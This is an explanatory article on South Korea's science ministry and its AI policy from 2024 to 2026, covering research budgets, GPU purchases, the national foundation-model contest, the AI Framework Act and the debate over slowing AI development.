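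Scientists objected that the government had not shown who belonged to these cartels. They warned that sudden cuts to ongoing projects would hurt students and junior researchers most, because their pay often depended on project grants. The dispute became a national scandal in February 2024, when security guards carried a graduate out of a KAIST ceremony for shouting at Yoon to restore the budget. The graduate was a spokesperson for a small opposition party, but many researchers with no political role shared the complaint.

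The warning about jobs has some support. New hiring at major public institutions under MSIT fell sharply at the height of the cuts and has not fully recovered, according to Bizhankook's *The Aftermath of the Previous Administration's R&D Budget Cuts Still Persists*.

The government raised research spending to 29.6 trillion won for 2025. This was still 1.5 trillion won below the 2023 level, even before adjusting for inflation, although basic research received a record 2.93 trillion won.

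The everyday AI programme that MSIT presented in April 2024 was also smaller than Lee had announced. Its 69 projects had a budget of 710.2 billion won, about a fifth less than the 909 billion promised the previous September. The two totals may not cover the same projects, so the difference doesn't prove that the ministry cut AI funding. The largest share, 288.1 billion won, went to AI in workplaces, including factories, farms and law firms. Another 230.9 billion was for teaching people to use AI and making it safe.

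#### The AI strategy council and the Seoul Summit

MSIT presented these projects on 4 April 2024 at the first meeting of a new AI strategy council. Lee co-chaired the council with Yeom Jae-ho, president of Taejae University. Its 32 members included 23 outside experts and officials from several ministries, according to Smart City Korea's *Government launches ‘AI Strategy Highest Level Council’* (2024). The council could advise on AI policy, but MSIT and the other ministries had to carry it out.

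At the meeting the ministry presented an estimate, made with the consulting firm Bain & Company, that AI could be worth 310 trillion won a year to the economy by 2026. About 60 percent of this would come from lower costs and the rest from new sales. The estimate assumed that South Korea would successfully introduce AI throughout its economy, which was very unlikely within two years, so it is more useful as a sign of the ministry's ambitions than as a forecast.

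In May South Korea and Britain hosted the AI Seoul Summit, six months after a first summit on AI safety in England. Lee chaired the ministers' session with the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. Sixteen companies, including Samsung Electronics and Naver, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep those risks within the limits they had set.

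These promises were voluntary, and the companies set their own limits. Still, the summit gave MSIT an international role in AI safety, alongside its main job of helping South Korean companies compete. It also added to the pressure for a national AI safety institute, which opened under the next minister.

### Yoo Sang-im: from advisory committee to GPU purchases

Yoo Sang-im took office on 16 August 2024. The National AI Committee started work the next month, with President Yoon as chair and Yeom as vice chair. The committee gave AI policy the president's direct attention, but its role was mainly advisory, and MSIT continued to prepare the most important proposals.

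The AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside ETRI, a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. Its tasks included testing AI models and studying their risks. The government set aside 3.6 billion won for 2025 to strengthen cooperation with other countries. It wanted the institute to agree with the United States and Britain to recognise one another's safety tests, which could spare companies from repeating them in each country.

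#### Continuity after martial law

President Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024. The National Assembly voted it down within hours and impeached Yoon on 14 December, which suspended his powers. Yoo remained minister, and the Assembly still passed the AI Framework Act before the end of the month.

On 13 January 2025 Yoo presented the ministry's annual plan to Choi Sang-mok, the finance minister and acting president. AI came first among nine tasks, ahead of biotechnology, quantum technology and basic research, according to Shin & Kim's *과학기술정보통신부, 2025년 업무계획 발표* (2025). The ministry aimed to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. It planned a national computing centre, detailed rules under the new Act and a research project of about 1 trillion won on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

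The ministry's AI work continued through the crisis partly because both main parties wanted to support the AI industry. In March 2025 the Assembly, where the opposition had a majority, added AI to the list of technologies that qualify for the highest tax credits. Companies could then claim 30 to 50 percent of their AI research costs and 15 to 35 percent of their investment in facilities. Career officials also kept working on plans they had started before the crisis.

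#### The computing plan of February 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed well despite American limits on chip exports to China. DeepSeek said it had used only 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market as a weaker version of its H100 processor. Some South Korean developers took this as good news, because it suggested that a country with limited computing power could still compete.

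MSIT drew a different lesson, that South Korea had too little computing power. The whole country had only 1,961 H100s in 2023, about as many processors as DeepSeek said it had used for one model, while Meta and Microsoft had about 150,000 each. Yoo therefore proposed a large expansion, which the National AI Committee considered on 20 February. The committee's plan illustrated the shortage by comparing two training runs. A global company had trained a model with 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside an AI model, in 54 days on about 16,000 H100s. A South Korean company with 512 H100s had needed 120 days to train a model less than a tenth of that size.

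The plan had three stages:

1. The government would immediately rent more GPUs from private companies and make fuller use of the data centre in Gwangju.
2. By mid-2026 it would add 18,000 advanced GPUs, with 10,000 bought during 2025 and 8,000 in a new national supercomputer.
3. The government and private companies would build a national AI computing centre for 2 trillion won. South Korean chips would make up half of its AI processors by 2030.

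The figure of 10,000 GPUs was based on a simple example in which ten companies each use 2,000 H100s for half the year to develop their own models, an average of 10,000 in use. That was enough to support several serious projects, but the example assumed that ten companies could use the processors well. The head of one AI company made the extremely optimistic prediction to officials that 10,000 GPUs would produce ten companies like DeepSeek by the end of the year. That company might have received some of the GPUs.

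The plan also included support for a few "national team" developers, under the working title World Best LLM. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI that powers ChatGPT. Some experts at the ministry's consultations had argued for concentrating support on a few developers because earlier programmes had spread money too thinly.

#### The supplementary budget of April 2025

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. Eleven days later the government published its follow-up to the computing plan and proposed an extra 1.836 trillion won in AI spending for that year. The original 2025 budget had 180.9 billion won for the same projects, so the proposal would have increased their funding elevenfold.

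| Item | Extra money proposed for 2025 (billion won) |
|---|---|
| Buying 10,000 GPUs | 1,460 |
| Renting 2,600 GPUs from private companies | 172.3 |
| Training and recruiting AI specialists | 56.5 |
| Investment fund for AI companies | 55 |
| Testing and promoting South Korean AI chips | 45.4 |
| Data for the World Best LLM teams | 30 |
| Other projects | about 17 |

The cost of the 10,000 GPUs had risen from an estimated 0.8 trillion won in February to 1.46 trillion, partly because the new figure also covered servers and a system for running the GPUs together. The ministry had not yet decided which processors to buy. Cloud companies would install the equipment in their own data centres, but a state agency would own it. This was faster than waiting for the national computing centre, which was not due to open until 2027.

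About 80 percent of the money was for buying GPUs and only 3 percent for people, although the ministry's analysis had found a serious shortage of both. South Korea produced about 2 percent of the world's leading AI researchers, and in 2024 a new researcher with a doctorate could earn three times as much at a top foreign company as at a large South Korean one. The government offered up to 2 billion won a year for each leading researcher recruited from abroad, but had only 5 billion won for this in 2025. It was easier to buy GPUs within a year than to train researchers, which may explain part of the imbalance.

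Up to five World Best LLM teams would receive GPUs, data and help with recruitment for up to three years. The ministry would review them every year and focus its support on the strongest. The government gave the project 193.6 billion won, most of it for renting GPUs until the new ones arrived.

The Assembly passed the supplementary budget on 1 May and kept the money for the 10,000 GPUs. Yoo stayed until July, about six weeks into Lee Jae-myung's presidency, and left most of the purchases to the next minister.

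## AI policy under Bae Kyung-hoon, July 2025 to December 2026

Bae Kyung-hoon became minister on 17 July 2025 and still held the post in December 2026. Most earlier ministers came from universities, but Bae had worked in industry for almost two decades. He has a doctorate in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, and worked for the defence company Samsung Thales and the mobile operator SK Telecom before joining the LG group. He became president of the group's AI laboratory, LG AI Research, in 2021, according to a profile by the Austrian ministry BMBWF (2026).

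Bae set out three aims when he took office, as Financial News' *Bae Kyung-hoon, Minister of Science and ICT, Inaugurated* (2025) reported. He wanted to make South Korea one of the top three AI powers and give everyone access to AI, to reform research funding with steadier support for basic science, and to train and keep more scientists. He also told staff that he preferred realistic goals.

Bae's AI goals soon became more ambitious. At a ministry forum in August 2026, he said that South Korean models needed to compete with the world's best two and that 2027 would be the decisive year, according to Nam Hyeok-woo's *배경훈 부총리 "2027년까지 AI 승부 봐야"* (2026). He warned that a country that failed in AI might fail in every industry.

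### Korean foundation models

MSIT began its main AI project in August 2025, using plans for the World Best LLM that Bae had inherited from Yoo Sang-im. The project helps South Korean companies build foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other developers can adapt. MSIT chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI (a subsidiary of the games company NCSoft) and the start-up Upstage.

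The support and the regular reviews, which eliminate the weaker teams, follow Yoo's plan. In January 2026 the ministry dropped NC AI and Naver Cloud. Naver's model included components from a Chinese model, which broke the requirement that teams build their models independently. In August the ministry promised a transparent procedure for reviewing objections to its evaluation. The contest puts Bae in an awkward position because his ministry is judging his former laboratory against its rivals.

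The contest keeps the government from relying on one company. However, Seo Hyo-bin (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*, reported criticism that it spreads GPUs among several companies at the start and takes too long to produce a winner. The third evaluation is due in early 2027.

In July 2026 MSIT still hoped to have a model among the world's top ten by the end of the year, according to Park Jun-ho (2026) in *과기정통부, 글로벌 최상위 '독자 AI 모델' 승부수*. Even that would leave a large gap to the leaders. Bae acknowledged the same month that the project was too small to produce a frontier model, one that can compete with the world's best. Each developer had support worth about 500 to 735 GPUs, Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reported in *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*. Bae thought a model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos would take about 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs.

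He therefore wanted to run two programmes, one to continue developing models for public services and industry and the other to try to build a frontier model. The ministry is considering how to connect them after the third evaluation. Concentrating GPUs on one frontier model would answer the criticism of the contest, but a poor choice of developer would then waste many more of them.

#### A free chatbot and a security model

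Bae has argued that research grants are not enough and that the government should also help create a market for South Korean models. Its largest attempt to do so so far is "AI for Everyone", a free chatbot and set of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for their users. In August 2026, MSIT chose three groups of companies, led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT, and planned to launch the service by the end of the year.

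The ministry proposed 250 billion won for the service in 2027, including rent for about 2,000 GPUs. An official told reporters that this would be enough for 10 million users a day, about a fifth of the population. To reach that many users, the service will have to attract people who already use foreign chatbots, many of which are also free.

On 20 July 2026 Bae announced a more specialised model that would find security weaknesses in software. Developers would further train existing South Korean models on security data and examples of vulnerabilities. Public bodies were to start using the result before the end of the year, and the government would then decide whether to offer it to companies. Further training costs much less than building a frontier model, but the quality of the original models will limit what it can achieve.

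Bae had already apologised to the National Assembly in October 2025 for a series of large hacking incidents. The AI action plan of February 2026 called for a Korean security model, partly so that public bodies would not have to send sensitive information about attacks to foreign AI companies.

### GPUs and the national computing centre

Bae greatly expanded Yoo's computing plan. In October 2025 he promised 50,000 GPUs by 2028 and 200,000 by 2030, as Financial News' *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon* (2025) reported. The government would be responsible for the first 50,000, two years earlier than it had originally planned. The 200,000 also includes GPUs that private companies buy, so the government can reach that target without paying for most of them.

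Later that month Nvidia announced it would supply more than 260,000 GPUs to South Korea, with up to 50,000 for the government and the rest for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. If the companies complete these purchases, the country will pass Bae's target. But the companies will use most of the processors for their own businesses, so universities and start-ups may still have too few.

With money from the 2025 supplementary budget, MSIT arranged for three cloud companies to install about 13,000 GPUs, more than the 10,000 it had planned. This is about a quarter of the action plan's target of 50,000 by the end of 2028, but the plan also describes that target as too small for a top-three AI power.

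The National AI Computing Center has made slower progress. No company bid in the first two tenders, in May and June 2025, when the government wanted a majority stake and the power to make its partners buy back its shares. The ministry relaxed the terms, and in October a group led by Samsung SDS made the only bid, for a site in Haenam on the south-western coast. The centre is now due to open in 2028, a year later than Yoo had planned. The delay makes the ministry rely more on space in private data centres, which was meant to be a temporary solution.

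### The AI Action Plan

The action plan for 2026 to 2028 has 99 tasks and 326 recommendations in 12 fields, from school education to defence. Each recommendation has a responsible ministry and a deadline. MSIT leads 121 of the recommendations, or 37 percent, while the education ministry leads 32 and the industry ministry 31.

MSIT's work under the plan includes a single platform for finding public and private data, a national institute for superintelligence research, and a plan to develop and use South Korean AI chips. The government also wants to change the law so that developers can train AI on copyrighted works first and pay later, if no market exists for that type of work and the owner has not refused permission.

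Ministries were supposed to complete 266 of the 326 recommendations by the end of 2026, only ten months after the government published the plan. But many of these call for another plan or a draft law, so a ministry can meet its deadline long before anyone benefits.

### The budgets for 2026 and 2027

MSIT's budget for 2026 is 23.8 trillion won, 13.1 percent more than in 2025. AX, which includes AI infrastructure, research and training, receives 5.1 trillion, about 21 percent of the total. Strategic technologies such as semiconductors, biotechnology and quantum computing receive 5.9 trillion. Another 4.5 trillion goes to basic research and support for scientists, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency.

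Other AI totals cover different spending. Bae's figure of 10.1 trillion won for 2026 includes every ministry, and he described it as triple the previous year's. The government's research budget includes 2.4 trillion won for AI, up 116.6 percent in a year. These amounts overlap, so they can't be added.

The 2027 budget proposal, which the cabinet approved on 1 September 2026, would bring a much larger change. It includes 29.6 trillion won for MSIT. Kim Ju-eun (2026), in *과기정통부 역대 최대 규모 2027년 예산안 발표*, described it as effectively the first budget that Lee Jae-myung's government had prepared from the start, and reported that part of the money would come from cuts to other programmes.

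| Budget (trillion won) | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSIT, total | 23.8 | 29.6 (proposed) | +24.5% |
| MSIT, AI | 5.1 | 9.4 (proposed) | +84.3% |
| Government research, total | 35.5 | 39.4 | +11.0% |
| Government research, AI | 2.4 | 4.0 | about +67% |
| Government research, basic science | 3.4 | 3.6 | about +6% |

AI would rise to about 32 percent of MSIT's budget and account for nearly three quarters of the budget's increase. The ministry would control 57 percent of all government AI spending, up from about half in 2026.

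Almost nine tenths of the increase, however, is for one purchase. MSIT wants to spend 3.85 trillion won, about 41 percent of its proposed AI budget, on 10,000 GPUs of the Vera Rubin class. Another 800 billion won would buy about a trillion tokens of high-quality training data (tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes). A programme to develop specialists in generative AI would receive only 25 billion won. As in the 2025 supplementary budget, far more money would go to equipment than to people. The ministry's AI budget could fall sharply once it has paid for the GPUs.

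The purchase also shows how much influence Bae has gained. On 20 July he was still trying to persuade the budget authorities and said the government had decided nothing. *배경훈 부총리 “베라루빈 1만장 추가 확보 총력”* (Jeong Yong-cheol, 2026) put the amount Bae wanted at nearly 4 trillion won. Six weeks later, the proposal included almost all of it. His higher rank may have helped, but so did a president who had made AI a priority.

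The National Assembly passed the state budget on 2 December 2026, by 181 votes to 34 with 36 abstentions. The largest dispute was over a new fund for future needs, which the parties agreed to create with 6.4 trillion won less spending than the government wanted, according to Park Yun-ho (2026), in *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과*. The Assembly cut only about 75 billion won from the government's proposal for research, as Jeong Jong-o (2026) reported in *내년 정부 연구개발 예산, 39조4000억 확정*.

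#### Is AI crowding out basic science?

The research budget partly supports the concern that AI is taking money from basic science. In 2026 the government is spending about 1 trillion won more on basic research than on AI research, but in 2027 it will spend more on AI. Basic science's share of the total will fall from about 9.6 percent to 9.1 percent, although Lee's government has a target of 10 percent.

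AI has taken most of the new money, but funding for basic research is still growing, unlike in 2024, when the previous government cut research spending as a whole. Basic research remains the largest item in MSIT's main science research programme, at 2.8 trillion won in 2026. The 6 percent rise for 2027 could still feel small to researchers, since inflation will absorb part of it and much of the money is already committed to existing projects.

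MSIT replies that it is expanding basic research and making it more secure. The ministry plans to increase the number of projects from 12,000 to 15,000 by 2030 and to fund most of them for three to five years instead of one to three. For 2027 it has promised more small grants and new ten-year projects outside the capital region. Bae also presented the expansion to other science ministers in Kyoto in October 2026, according to Jeong Jong-o's *배경훈 "과학기술 정책, 대전환 필요한 시점"*.

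Longer grants would help scientists plan difficult work, which is hard to do with funding that may end after a year. They don't determine how much of the money will go to research unrelated to AI. The government also plans 40 university centres that combine basic research with AI. If these take a growing share of the basic research budget, AI could crowd out other subjects even while the total rises.

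### What the AI Framework Act gives the ministry to do

The National Assembly passed the AI Framework Act on 26 December 2024. The government published it as law on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act makes MSIT responsible for a national AI plan every three years, and the action plan is the first of these plans. It also gives the ministry work on technical standards, training data, data centres and support for small companies.

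The same law imposes duties on AI companies:

- **Transparency:** companies must tell people when a product uses generative AI or high-impact AI, and label AI-generated content.
- **Safety:** developers of the most powerful models must identify and reduce risks.
- **High-impact AI:** companies must manage risks and provide human oversight when they use AI in areas such as health care, hiring and lending. They can ask MSIT to confirm whether a system falls into this category.
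- **Local representatives:** large foreign companies must appoint an agent in South Korea.

MSIT can investigate suspected violations, order companies to correct them, and impose fines of up to 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars). For a large company, an order to change or stop a service would matter far more than the fine.

The ministry promised not to impose fines under the Act for at least the first year, to give companies time to understand the rules. In September 2026 Bae was still describing the government's work on the Act as institutional preparation. A gentle start may be reasonable for a new law with broad terms, but it means nobody yet knows how strictly MSIT will apply it.

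#### Promoter and regulator

The Act makes the ministry both a promoter and a regulator of AI. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's 2026 version of the Act has 17 articles on developing the technology and industry and 10 on ethics and trustworthiness. The three articles that the Assembly has added since 2024 are all about development, and provide for help with the cost of using AI products and for new research institutes.

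Counting articles is a crude test, since one strict rule can outweigh many promises of support. A better reason for concern is that MSIT also chooses which companies receive public GPUs, helps them build models and wants those models to rank among the world's best. If one of these companies broke the safety rules, the ministry would have to penalise a company it had funded and whose success it had publicly promised.

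South Korean civil-society groups have also criticised the Act for giving too little protection to people affected by AI. They object that it bans no uses of AI and that people harmed by AI systems have few ways to seek redress. Companies tend to want looser rules. At the ministry's forum in August 2026, experts called for fewer restrictions on data and model development before products reach the market, but wanted to keep safety standards and liability for harm.

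MSIT replies that promotion and safety support each other, because people will not use AI they don't trust. A ministry that does both can also draw on its knowledge of the technology when it writes rules. This is a fair argument for giving MSIT a role in regulation, but not for having it also investigate the companies it funds. The Act gives a legal basis to the AI Safety Institute, which could provide a second opinion, but the institute is part of a state research body that MSIT oversees.

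### Bae's case against slowing down

In September 2026 several leaders of American AI companies called for slower development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that safety research and testing needed time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also supported slowing down, while President Donald Trump's administration opposed new restrictions, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Güney Kore Bilim Bakanı Bae* (2026).

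In a social media post on 16 September, reported by Kim Dong-won, Bae answered that South Korea could not risk slowing down. He argued that a country that already leads can adjust its speed, but South Korea is trying to catch up and create new markets at the same time. He expected countries with AI close to human ability to gain an advantage in industry, the economy and national security. He also argued that South Korea needed to move beyond language models to systems that can see and act in factories and other workplaces.

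Bae listed three problems that needed serious preparation: the investment race between leading companies, the way they obtain data, and the unpredictable effects of high-impact AI. He said the government should quickly develop safeguards against deepfakes, cyberattacks, privacy violations and job losses. He called his approach "speed responsibility" and compared it to driving with both an accelerator and working brakes.

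His distinction between leaders and followers is somewhat persuasive. If South Korean models are well behind the best, a pause in Seoul would do little to reduce the dangers of the most advanced systems. But the argument weakens as his policy succeeds, because the government is buying 10,000 GPUs to join the leaders. In July, Bae had explained that governments wanted to control frontier models because they were "almost like nuclear weapons". That comparison makes strong safeguards more urgent for any country that builds one.

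Deepfakes, privacy violations and job losses can harm South Koreans even if the country never catches up in AI. Park Ji-hwan, head of the AI company ThinkforBL, argued that research should continue, but that the country should decide separately how far to use the results, with stricter rules for riskier systems. Kim Dong-hwan, head of another AI company, 42Maru, wanted the government to support the industry while strengthening safety rules, after a public debate with the groups affected.
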